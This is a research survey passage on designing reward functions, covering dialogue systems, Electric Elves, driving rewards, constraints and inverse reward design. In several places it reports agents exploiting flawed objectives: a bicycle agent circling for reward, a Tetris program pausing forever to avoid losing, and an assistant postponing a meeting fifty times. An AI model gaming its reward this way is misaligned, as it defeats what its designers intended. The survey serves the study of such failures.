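A call earned +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise, with no penalty for extra turns. 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version that chose at random between the permitted actions. Singh and colleagues used these calls to estimate the transition probabilities, solved the resulting MDP, and tested the best policy on 21 other employees, who made 124 calls.

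| | Random choices | Learned policy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit (−1 to 3) | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Callers' verdict (−1 bad to 1 good) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Task completion probably improved, but callers did not rate the system higher. They gave the best and worst ratings less often, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why.

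The learned policy began with the broad question and used narrower ones if it had to ask again. For the most part, it checked what it had heard only when the recogniser's confidence was low. That would have been hard to predict from the reward, because a reader might have expected NJFun to check everything when extra turns carried no penalty. One possible reason it didn't is that a recogniser can also mishear the answer to a check. With only 311 calls, some of the choices may also have been due to chance.

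Under the MDP, the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.534, which corresponds to completing 77% of tasks, but the actual completion rate was 64%. The optimizer's curse would produce a gap in this direction, because the same calls were used to choose the policy and to estimate its value. With only 21 test callers, though, some of the gap could be due to chance.

Experience with the system also mattered. On callers' first two tasks, completion fell from 66% to 55%, which was not a significant change. On their last four, it rose from 46% to 69%. Four of every six training tasks came from people who had already used NJFun, so the policy suited them best. This advantage for experienced callers came from the number of tasks each person did, not from the reward function.

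Other changes to the objective made little difference. Singh and colleagues found that a reward with partial credit would have led to almost the same policy, and that any reasonable discount factor gave the same result. They had let the system choose only among sensible actions, and the better ones were largely the same with or without partial credit.

### ELVIS and callers' satisfaction

Marilyn Walker had earlier tried to derive the objective from callers' opinions. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) describes ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the telephone. In training, 73 people made 219 calls to a version that varied its strategy at random. After each call they filled in a questionnaire, and their answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40.

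A method called PARADISE then used regression to predict satisfaction from measurements of the call. The resulting formula was

performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

Completion is whether the caller reported finishing the task. Recognition measures how well the system understood the caller, interruptions are how often the caller talked over the system, and rejections are how often the system replied that it had not understood. Walker put all four on a common scale before fitting the weights, so the weights can be compared. The formula explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and about as much in calls not used to fit it.

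Surprisingly, the weight on rejections gives ELVIS credit for failing to understand people. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, which may be why the regression added something back. A regression finds what correlated with satisfaction in past calls, which may not be what caused it. With this weight, a system that could decide when to reject what it heard might have learned to do so too often. But ELVIS could choose only how to lead the conversation, how to summarize a folder, and how to read out several messages, so the weight was unlikely to do harm.

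ELVIS could let callers phrase requests freely or lead them through narrow questions. It learned to ask narrow questions, which was easy to foresee from its reward formula. Recognition had the largest weight in the formula, and the recognition score averaged 0.88 with narrow questions and 0.72 without them. Narrow questions made calls longer, but the formula did not include call length.

Six new people then made 18 calls to a slightly simplified version of the learned policy. Average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in training (p = 0.047). But training calls with narrow questions had already averaged 28.9, so the other learned choices can account for at most 2.8 points. Calls also grew from about 312 to 369 seconds, and interruptions rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call even though they had a negative weight.

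Walker notes that completing the tasks would have been useless as the only reward, because callers could finish them with any of the strategies. She also warns that the callers were new to ELVIS and had only a few messages in each folder. Regular users with hundreds of messages might prefer something else, and the formula would then need new ratings.

NJFun and ELVIS each improved on roughly what their rewards measured. NJFun's reward measured task completion, which rose while users' ratings stayed flat. User satisfaction rose in ELVIS, where the reward was an estimate of it. However, ELVIS was tested with only six callers, too few to settle whether fitting the reward to ratings is the better method.

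### Twenty points for success

Later research systems mostly went back to a simple hand-set reward. Many of them were POMDPs, which keep probabilities over what the caller might want. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, give the usual formula for a call with N turns:

R = 20 × success − N

Success is 1 if the system gave the caller everything requested and 0 if it didn't. A successful call of eight turns therefore scores 20 − 8 = 12, and a failed one scores 0 − 8 = −8. The best policy depends only on the ratio of the success reward to the per-turn penalty. An extra turn is justified if it raises the chance of success by at least 1/20, or 5 percentage points. If using a turn to check the caller's choice of restaurant would raise that chance from 80% to 84%, the system should not check.

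Callers to a restaurant guide and callers to a laptop shop probably wouldn't both settle on 5 points. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), Tim Paek of Microsoft criticized how researchers set such numbers. He wrote that a system's overall behaviour is "very sensitive" to the reward function, which designers almost always set by intuition. He added that a fixed penalty per turn may suit someone booking a flight but not someone who wants to explore holiday prices.

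His other objection was commercial. If a customer complains about one puzzling action in the middle of a call, the developer of a rule-based system can find the rule responsible and change it. Fixing a learned policy may require changing the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, and each of these changes can alter other actions as well. For example, a customer might want the day-and-month system to ask for the month but not the day. Raising the weight on missing values won't help, because the system starts asking both questions at the same weight. The developer would need a separate weight for the month.

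Paek offered no experiment to support the claim about sensitivity, and NJFun learned similar policies under two rewards, which counts somewhat against it. He also thought reinforcement learning could save developers a lot of work by giving them a first draft of a policy. But he doubted they would give up control of the dialogue unless the learned policies always beat their own.

### Re-balancing success and length

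Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) tested how much the reward of 20 for a successful dialogue matters in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They expected that too large a reward would let the system irritate the caller with repeated questions, and that too small a reward would lead it to offer something before establishing what the caller wanted.

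Training a new policy for every possible balance would have taken too many calls. Instead, they trained one policy per domain that received the weights as an input, using 3,000 simulated calls with different weights. They then tried nine balances and picked one by hand, near the point where more weight on success stopped raising the success rate. Finally, they trained ordinary policies with the old and new balances, on 4,000 simulated calls each. The last two columns of the table apply the original formula, 20 × success − N, to both policies:

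| Domain | Success, old reward | Success, new reward | Turns, old | Turns, new | Original score, old | Original score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
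| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The new reward for success was 47 for laptops, 30 for televisions and Cambridge hotels, and 14 for Cambridge restaurants. One of the two San Francisco domains got 30 and the other 47, but the paper's text and table differ on which got which. Success rose in five domains and fell in Cambridge restaurants, the only domain where the new reward was lower than the old one. Ultes and colleagues attribute the drop to their shortcut, which wrongly estimated how success depends on the weights in that domain, and say that a minimum weight on success would have prevented it.

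In four domains, the policy trained with the larger reward scored better even under the original formula, which suggests that the larger reward did more than change the system's priorities. Leaving aside any discounting, training with the original reward had stopped short of the best policy for that formula, and a larger reward for success helped it get closer. The number 20 therefore both set how many turns a success was worth and guided a learning program. A reader who took it only as a statement of priorities would have expected the laptop system to succeed more often than it did.

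Paek's phrase "very sensitive" seems too strong for most of these results. Raising the reward for success from 20 to 30 changed the success rate by about 5 points for televisions and Cambridge hotels. Behaviour may have changed more, since two policies can succeed equally often while asking quite different questions. All the callers were simulated, so the experiment could not show which balance people would have preferred.

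### Did the call succeed?

Using the formula also requires knowing whether a call succeeded. In a simulation, the caller's goal is set in the program, and in an experiment, the researchers assign the task. A company's real callers have their own goals, which the company isn't told in advance. Su and colleagues report that even paid volunteers failed to follow their instructions exactly in at least 20% of calls.

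*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a volunteer who has to find an expensive English restaurant and get its telephone number and address. The system suggests a restaurant and gives the number, and the volunteer says goodbye without asking for the address. The call failed by the standard of the task, but the volunteer counts it as a success. If the system had been trained on the task-based result, it would have lost 20 points even though it answered every question correctly.

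Callers' own ratings are also hard to rely on, because many callers won't stay on the line to give one and those who do are often inaccurate. The Cambridge group that built these systems at first discarded every call where the volunteer's rating disagreed with the task record. In 2015, Su and colleagues instead trained a neural network on simulated calls to predict a call's success from the conversation alone. Trained on 18,000 calls, it matched the true label more than 93% of the time. They then used its predictions to train a dialogue policy on 500 calls from paid volunteers. The older method needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. In a later test, volunteers rated 89.5% of calls successful with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with policies trained by the older method, a difference that could be due to chance.

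The 2016 system learned to predict success from conversations with people instead of simulated calls. It asked users for a rating only when its prediction was uncertain, and it allowed for mistakes in those ratings. Su and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of ratings they needed. They still set the 20 points and the penalty per turn by hand. A person could read those two numbers, but not the criterion for success, which was now inside a learned model.

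El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, tried to learn the whole reward. They used 740 calls, each rated from −1 to 1, to a system that booked visits from telephone engineers. One of their methods estimated how good each stage of a call was and rewarded the system for moving to a better one. As with the potentials of Ng and colleagues, the intermediate terms cancel, so a call's total reward depends on where it ends. The other method set a reward for each kind of step to bring the totals as close as possible to the ratings. On average, the totals differed from the ratings by 0.31 with the first method and 0.29 with the second.

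Both methods scored some calls that ended with a booking far too highly. The callers had accepted a different appointment from the one they had planned and were unhappy about it. The system did not record this, so no choice of rewards could separate these bookings from good ones. Calls where the caller hung up caused a similar problem until El Asri and colleagues added a state for them. Adding such a state may not be enough in other systems, because someone who hangs up on an airline may have given up or may have heard the price they were asking about.

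Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, derived a reward from user ratings before any system existed. Six people secretly played the part of an in-car music player while 21 volunteers used it in a driving simulator and rated it. Rieser and Lemon also used the recorded conversations to build a simulated user for training. With real users, the learned policy earned almost 18 times as much reward as one that imitated the average human operator, but users rated it only about 10% higher. The 18-fold difference is less impressive than it looks, because the ratio of two rewards depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary.

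### From turn penalties to checked results

Large language models now do most of what these systems did. A single model can interpret a request, decide what to do, look up or change records by calling other software, and write the reply. Developers usually adapt a ready-made model with written instructions instead of choosing a reward for each turn. When a customer complains about an odd action, the developer can add a sentence to the instructions, though it is hard to predict what else that sentence will change.

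Developers still need to score conversations when they test these models or train them further. In τ-bench, published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in 2024, one language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight, and another plays the company's agent. The agent scores 1 if the company's database ends up in the correct state and the replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, adds tasks in which the customer must also do something, such as change a phone setting.

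In 2025 and 2026, developers also used such checks as training rewards, often with simulated customers. When a request has no single correct result, developers commonly have another language model grade the conversation against a list of criteria instead.

A score of 1 or 0 for the final result closely resembles NJFun's reward. It needs no weights, but it drops the distinction Levin and colleagues made between a wrong value and a missing one. Suppose an agent cannot find out which of two flights a customer wants to cancel. Under a reward of 1 or 0, it does better on average by guessing than by doing nothing. With the weights in the day-and-month example, a 50-50 guess would carry an expected penalty of 5 points, and leaving the field blank would carry a penalty of 2.

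## Where did planners find solutions their designers had not foreseen?

The dialogue system that hangs up at once was a teaching example with a foreseeable problem. Systems that people built and ran have surprised their designers, but some of the best-known surprises came from programs that learned by trial and error or had no utility function.

### Office assistants that moved meetings

In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California gave each member of their group a software assistant called Friday. The assistants, known together as the Electric Elves, rescheduled meetings when someone was late, found speakers for research talks and ordered lunch. Early tests went well, but Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report serious mistakes once the system ran around the clock:

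- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

None of these mistakes came from maximizing a utility function. At the time, Friday copied its user's past choices using decision trees, which are branching rules learned from examples. A second tree determined whether it should act alone or ask the user. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted anyway. In both of the mistakes that affected Tambe, Friday generalized too far from a few examples, and it cancelled the research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. The 50 postponements followed a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone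 else.

The researchers then replaced the trees with an MDP with 2,800 states for each meeting. Its reward function added points for holding the meeting, having the user there and getting the user's own answer. It subtracted points for keeping people waiting, rescheduling and contacting the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a window on the user's screen. None of the four mistakes happened again. Scerri and colleagues explain that a wrong cancellation now carried a high penalty, so Friday asked first, and that one long postponement scored better than many short ones.

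The weights only partly explain why the repeated postponements ended. The function also made the penalty for rescheduling infinite from the fourth time onwards, which ruled out 50 postponements whatever the other numbers were.

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and Scerri and colleagues describe the remaining errors as minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. If no serious mistake occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such mistakes is about 3/n, or one in 233 for 700 meetings. The ten users belonged to the research group testing the system, and other offices might have judged it differently.

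The system still had effects that its reward function did not describe. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. The reward function did not include privacy, but the MDP could not have protected it anyway, because posting locations was a fixed feature of the system.

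Experiments on the MDP revealed another surprise. As the cost of rescheduling rose, Friday at first asked its user in more states and then in fewer. A small example shows why. Suppose the user has a 50% chance of being late, and that leaving the others waiting costs 10. Asking costs 2 and always gets a correct answer. If rescheduling costs c, the expected costs are

reschedule without asking: c

leave the meeting as it is: 0.5 × 10 = 5

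ask first: 2 + 0.5c

Asking is best only when c is between 4 and 6. Below that range, the penalty for a needless postponement is too small to justify asking, and above it, Friday does better to leave the meeting unchanged. A reader of the function might well have expected Friday to ask more often as the penalty for mistakes rose. The behaviour was sensible, but the researchers discovered it by solving the MDP many times.

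### A bicycle and a paused game

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used learning rather than planning to get an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

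Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and 0 for each metre it moves further away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and loses them on the other, so it earns about 60 per lap. After 17 laps, it has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling. Potential-based shaping rules out this mistake because the gains and losses around a loop cancel.

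The reward may not fully explain the circling. A lap is 188 metres long, so circling earns 0.32 per metre, while riding straight earns 1. An agent that heavily discounts later rewards would do better to ride straight, even with the flawed function. Randløv and Alstrøm also point out that a bicycle is very stable on circles of a certain size, which may have made circling easier to learn. They noticed the problem by looking at the agent's path, and changed the reward to depend on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal.

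A program that Tom Murphy VII described in 2013 came closer to planning. It played Nintendo games by trying out sequences of button presses in an emulator and keeping those that improved its objective. It had built this objective by finding locations in the game's memory whose values tended to rise while a person played. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly, then paused the game just before losing and left it paused, because every way of continuing led to a lower score on its objective. Removing the pause button would have prevented this solution, but someone would have had to foresee it first.

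### A forest model that takes hours to run

An odd solution is harder to spot in a forest, where it may take decades to appear, than when it shows up as a circle on a map. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor and colleagues, 2017) uses an MDP for part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon. The map has about a million cells, each described by 13 variables. Whenever lightning starts a fire, the policy determines whether to fight it or let it burn.

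The researchers wrote several reward functions to represent different interests. One of them, called "politics", represents a decision-maker who doesn't have to pay for firefighting. Suppose fighting a fire costs $2 million and saves timber and clean air worth $500,000. The policy should let the fire burn under the full function, which counts the firefighting cost, and fight it under the politics function. Anyone could predict this from the rewards, but the later effects are harder to foresee because putting out a fire leaves fuel for the next one.

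Designers cannot easily check these effects by changing a reward and rerunning the model. *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (2017) reports that a single 100-year simulation takes up to seven hours, so the researchers assemble new histories from pieces of stored ones. They can reuse the weather from the stored data because fighting a fire doesn't affect it. Users can then edit the rewards in a tool called MDPvis and see the results as fan charts, which plot the middle and the extremes of many simulated histories over time.

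McGregor and colleagues designed MDPvis to help people find errors in the specification, the code, the connections between programs and the optimization. Suppose a chart shows that a policy fights every fire for a century. The specification may omit the cost of firefighting, the model may underestimate how fast fuel builds up, or a bug may reset the fuel after each fire. The fuel chart would help to separate these explanations, since fuel that never builds up suggests an error in the model or the code. To use the chart this way, the user has to know what a plausible forest looks like.

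### Four causes

In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model on human ratings. The model learned to write what people had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit text. The same bug reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from normal language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished. The reward in this case was a trained network, but a wrong sign can have the same effect in a hand-written function.

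| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted attribute | Friday's rule ignored the nuisance of postponing a meeting | A cost for rescheduling, and a limit of three |
| Wrong weight | The bicycle's reward gave metres lost a weight of zero | A reward based on the bicycle's heading |
| Faulty model | Sepsis programs wrongly estimated that sicker patients needed less treatment | Only doses that doctors had often used |
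| Coding error | The language model's reward had the wrong sign | The correct sign |

The first two causes overlap, since a weight of zero has the same effect as leaving an attribute out. A careful reader could find either in the function itself. Finding a faulty model requires knowledge of the world, and someone who reads only the formula in the design document may miss a coding error. When an agent exploits a loophole, DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That explanation fits the bicycle better than the sepsis programs, whose reward was reasonable.

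We cannot tell from these cases how often planners surprise their designers. Few people would write a paper about a planner that did what its author expected, so surprising results, such as a bicycle that rides in circles, are overrepresented. On the other hand, researchers usually fix obvious failures before they publish, and many of those failures never appear in print. A systematic review of published functions can at least count the flaws in them.

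### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. They also devised eight checks for flaws in a reward function, most of which can be done without a training run.

One check compares three trips: the car reaches its destination, it stays parked, or it crashes halfway. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. Suppose a function gives 10 points per kilometre and −40 for a collision, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. The totals are

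arrive: 10 × 10 = 100

stay parked: 0

crash halfway: 5 × 10 − 40 = 10

The function ranks the crash above staying parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for this comparison, and seven of the nine functions had the same flaw.

Raising the penalty to 150 corrects the order, because the crash now scores −100. But the function may still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the chance of success, p, at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. Here 100p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p is 1/2. The car then completes one trip for every crash on average. Since the crash comes halfway through a trip, the distance per collision is

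[p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × 10 km = 15 km

A car that crashed every 16 kilometres would therefore score better than one that never left the garage. In this simple function, the break-even distance between crashes is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. A designer who wanted at most one collision in 500,000 kilometres would need a penalty of 5 million points, although a whole trip earns only 100. Few people would arrive at that number by choosing weights that seem reasonable.

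None of the nine published functions required the car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the most cautious one, a car would be acceptable even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers are estimated to. Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to one of the functions because it was for a racing video game.

One could defend these functions by arguing that a large penalty teaches an untrained program not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value during training. Their calculations leave out discounting, though most of the papers they reviewed used it to help the program learn. The review therefore shows what the functions rank highest, not how often the trained cars crashed.

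In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward depended on how the car drove as well as on the results. The car gained reward for staying near the centre of its lane, for example, or lost reward for changing lanes, which could discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian. The designers of one racing program reported that their cars did not take the best line through the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

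Rewarding results directly is also difficult. Suppose the function gives credit for the share of the route completed. One taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50%, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi. A function that only adds up kilometres cannot express this preference.

One suggested way to combine attributes with different units is to convert them all to money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, or $11.60 for a one-in-a-million risk of death. The pathologist who advised Pathfinder had valued the same risk at $20. At either value, saving a passenger $5 worth of time would not justify a route that adds this risk. Using money makes the weights easier to discuss, but someone still has to assign dollar values to frightening a passenger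 or breaking a traffic law.

### Reward design by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues that they had designed their rewards by writing a weighted sum, training a program with it, and then changing the weights or attributes until they liked the results. This trial and error may explain why the review found no spectacular loopholes like the circling bicycle. It may also produce a function that works only with the program and training time the team used.

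In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that a reward function could suit one learning algorithm, or one choice of its settings, but not another. They found the same problem when they watched experts design rewards. Similarly, dialogue researchers who raised the reward for success got better results even when scored by the original formula. Some of what a designer learns from trial and error is therefore about the learning program rather than the task.

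In these experiments, an agent moves around a grid with food in one place and water in another, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Simple measures like this can give a learning program too little guidance, so designers often replace them with more detailed rewards, as Booth and colleagues point out.

The experts typically asked how good each situation was, and gave better situations higher rewards. But the agent maximizes the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 if it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 if it is thirsty. The order is sensible. An agent that travels between food and water might spend 30% of its time in the best condition, 20% in the middle one and 50% thirsty, which gives an average of

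0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4

An agent that stays beside the water never eats. It is always hungry but never thirsty, so its reward averages 0.5 per step. Lowering the reward for this state to 0.3 would make travelling the better choice, because travelling would then average 0.36 and staying 0.3. The designer has to compare whole histories instead of single steps to see the difference.

Calarina Muslimani and colleagues turned this comparison into a score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person ranks several sets of possible histories, and the program calculates how closely the reward function's ranking agrees. For the three car trips, the function with a penalty of 40 ranks two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, for a score of (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a small study with 11 practitioners, people who saw the score were 41% more successful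 at choosing reward functions that led to good policies. The score can reveal a flaw only if the ranked histories include one where the flaw matters.

### Revising the model until it is good enough

Decision analysts also revise their functions after seeing the results. In a 1984 paper, the psychologist Lawrence Phillips called a model "requisite" when it is sufficient to solve the problem. The people responsible for a decision build a simple model with an analyst and compare its recommendation with their own judgment. If the two differ, they look for a mistake in the model or change their minds. They stop when further work produces no new insights.

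This differs from the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticize in the reason for each change. They accept changes that follow from a better understanding of what the designer wants. If a team sees its car brake late and realizes it forgot that passengers would be afraid, it should add that fear as an attribute. But if the team lowers the collision penalty because the program keeps the car still, it has changed the task description to suit the program.

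A large part of Phillips's method is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies each number to see whether the decision changes. Scerri and colleagues did this for Friday. Small changes to the penalties for rescheduling and waiting hardly affected the policy near the numbers in use. The policy was much less stable when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user, though small changes around the number they had chosen made little difference. Friday's designers could therefore tolerate small errors in all three numbers, but other offices might need numbers at which the policy is less stable.

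The analysis varies only the numbers already in the model, so it would not have shown that users cared about privacy. Phillips's method could show this if a user mentioned it when the group discussed the results. The method depends on people looking at the recommended option and noticing what is wrong with it, which is practical for a single decision about where to build a factory but much less so for a policy with 2,800 states per meeting.

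### Limits that the agent may not cross

A designer can also forbid some results outright. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagine a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose a "dont-disturb" constraint, for instance that the program must never delete a file without a copy on tape. If a plan would delete such a file, the planner can add a step that copies it first, or look for another plan. If no safe plan exists, it refuses the order.

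Under a weaker constraint, "restore", the agent should tidy up when it has finished, for instance by compressing files that it had to open. Direct orders take priority over restore constraints but not over dont-disturb constraints. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started, so doing nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, and no set of them can contradict itself.

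Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their method cannot make trade-offs. A planner would refuse to delete one worthless file without a copy even if the whole system were about to fail. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings, that nothing else changes them, and that every action has a predictable effect.

The Electric Elves dropped the last of these assumptions. Users could forbid a state or an action, and the planner then looked for the best policy that had no chance of breaking the rule. Some users forbade moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required Friday to ask them in certain situations. If the rules forbade every action in some state, the planner also had to avoid any earlier action that could lead there. Ten rules collected from all the users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the MDP.

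Suppose such a rule forbids the robot in the small grid from ever entering the −1 exit. At (3,2), beside that exit, the robot could slip into it while moving up or down, so the only permitted move is left into the wall. At (4,1), below the exit, the only permitted move is down into the edge. With a step reward of −0.04, a robot that starts at (3,1) needs 10.31 steps on average instead of 8.42. The rule lowers its expected utility only from 0.611 to 0.588 and removes the 3% chance of ending in the −1 exit.

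If the correct reward for each step is −2, the best unrestricted policy heads for the nearest exit and has an expected total of about −6, while the robot restricted by the same rule gets −19.6. A constraint that protects against a weight that is too low also overrides a weight that is right.

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes an agent that has not been told which side effects its user would mind. The agent asks the user, and tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. If every route to its goal involves crossing a carpet or opening a door, it asks about those and not about a vase in another room. It can ask only about side effects that its model includes.

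### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should not take its reward function literally. They assume that the author tested the function in some environment and probably chose one that led to good behaviour there. The agent can then work backwards to what the author may have wanted:

P(true | written) ∝ P(true) · P(written | true)

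The first term on the right is what the agent believed beforehand. The second is the chance that an author with those true wishes would write this function. It grows with exp(β × V), where V is the true reward that the function's policy earns in the test environment and β measures how carefully the author chooses.

Suppose a robot has to cross a yard, and each step costs 1. The path takes four steps, and a shortcut over the grass takes two. The author can write a function that charges 3 for crossing the grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one with no charge, which sends it over the grass. The robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass really does 3 points of harm or none, and considers both equally likely. With β = 1:

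| | Grass is harmed | Grass is not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward if the author writes the charge | −4 | −4 |
| True reward if the author writes no charge | −5 | −2 |
| Chance that the author writes the charge | 73% | 12% |

The 73% is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), and the other figure is calculated the same way. If the author wrote the charge, the probability that the grass matters rises from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86%.

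The robot then moves to a yard where the shortcut crosses wet concrete, which the function doesn't cover. A literal planner takes the shortcut because it saves two steps. The test yard had no concrete, so the author would have been equally likely to write this function whether or not concrete mattered, and the function therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about concrete. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that crossing would do 50 points of harm, the shortcut has an expected reward of −27, and the robot takes the path instead.

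The result depends on those earlier beliefs. If they made +50 and −50 equally likely as the reward for crossing concrete, the average would be zero and the robot would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a planner that avoids risk, for example by judging each route by its worst plausible reward. In their simulations, lava appeared only after the designer had written the function, and this planner entered it much less often than one that maximised the function as written. The same caution would make a robot avoid harmless new things, such as paving of a different colour.

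The robot must also recognise when something is new. If its sensors classify wet concrete as path, it has no reason to be uncertain. The method also assumes that the designer chose the function for the results it actually produces, which is doubtful for many of the driving rewards. If a team lowered the collision penalty to get its program moving, an agent that assumed a competent planner in the test environment could wrongly conclude that the team considered crashes unimportant.

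Two later methods collect more evidence from the reward function's author. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate function for each test environment, and the program combines them. In user studies, this was faster and easier than writing one function for all environments, and it led to better solutions. If the author in the yard example also penalized grass in a second, similar yard, the probability that grass matters would rise from 86% to 97%. This calculation treats the two functions as independent evidence, so 97% is too high if the author copied the first one. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the author instead chooses between candidate functions, and the program selects questions that should reduce its uncertainty about the true reward.

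In their 2026 work on catastrophic objectives, Marklund and colleagues assume that the written reward function depends on what the designer wants, and that the environment where the agent will act has no further influence on it. In this setting, the designer writes the function once and cannot adjust it to that environment. The Electric Elves researchers, however, wrote their reward function after seeing what their assistants did in their own office. Marklund and colleagues' result on how much information a safe objective needs therefore doesn't apply directly to designers who can watch the agent at work and correct it, as long as they can tolerate its first mistakes.

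## Can people predict behaviour from a written objective?

A designer who cannot tolerate an agent's first mistakes must foresee them by reading its objective. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly in small artificial tasks. Some experiments used logical rules as the objective, and others used reward functions.

### Rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what a robot must do and when. A typical rule requires something to be true throughout a period, or at some point during it. Engineers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, but none included an experiment with outside readers.

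Their own experiment had 62 participants, some of them specialists in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. For each starting position and set of rules, they chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, some plan that obeys them loses, or no plan can obey them.

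Suppose a blue player starts at home, and the rules for the first 20 steps are:

- at some point, blue is at the flag
- at some point, blue is at home
- at all times, blue is at least two squares from any red player

The three rules permit a loss, although they look like a description of winning. Blue starts at home, which already satisfies the second rule, so a plan in which blue goes to the flag and stays there obeys all three.

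Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correct answer was "every plan wins" in half of the cases, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. Someone who ignored the rules, gave that answer 70% of the time and split the rest equally between the other two would have scored 42.5%.

Participants tended to approve the rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when blue could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In the example above, fetching the flag and returning is the first plan that comes to mind, and it obeys the rules.

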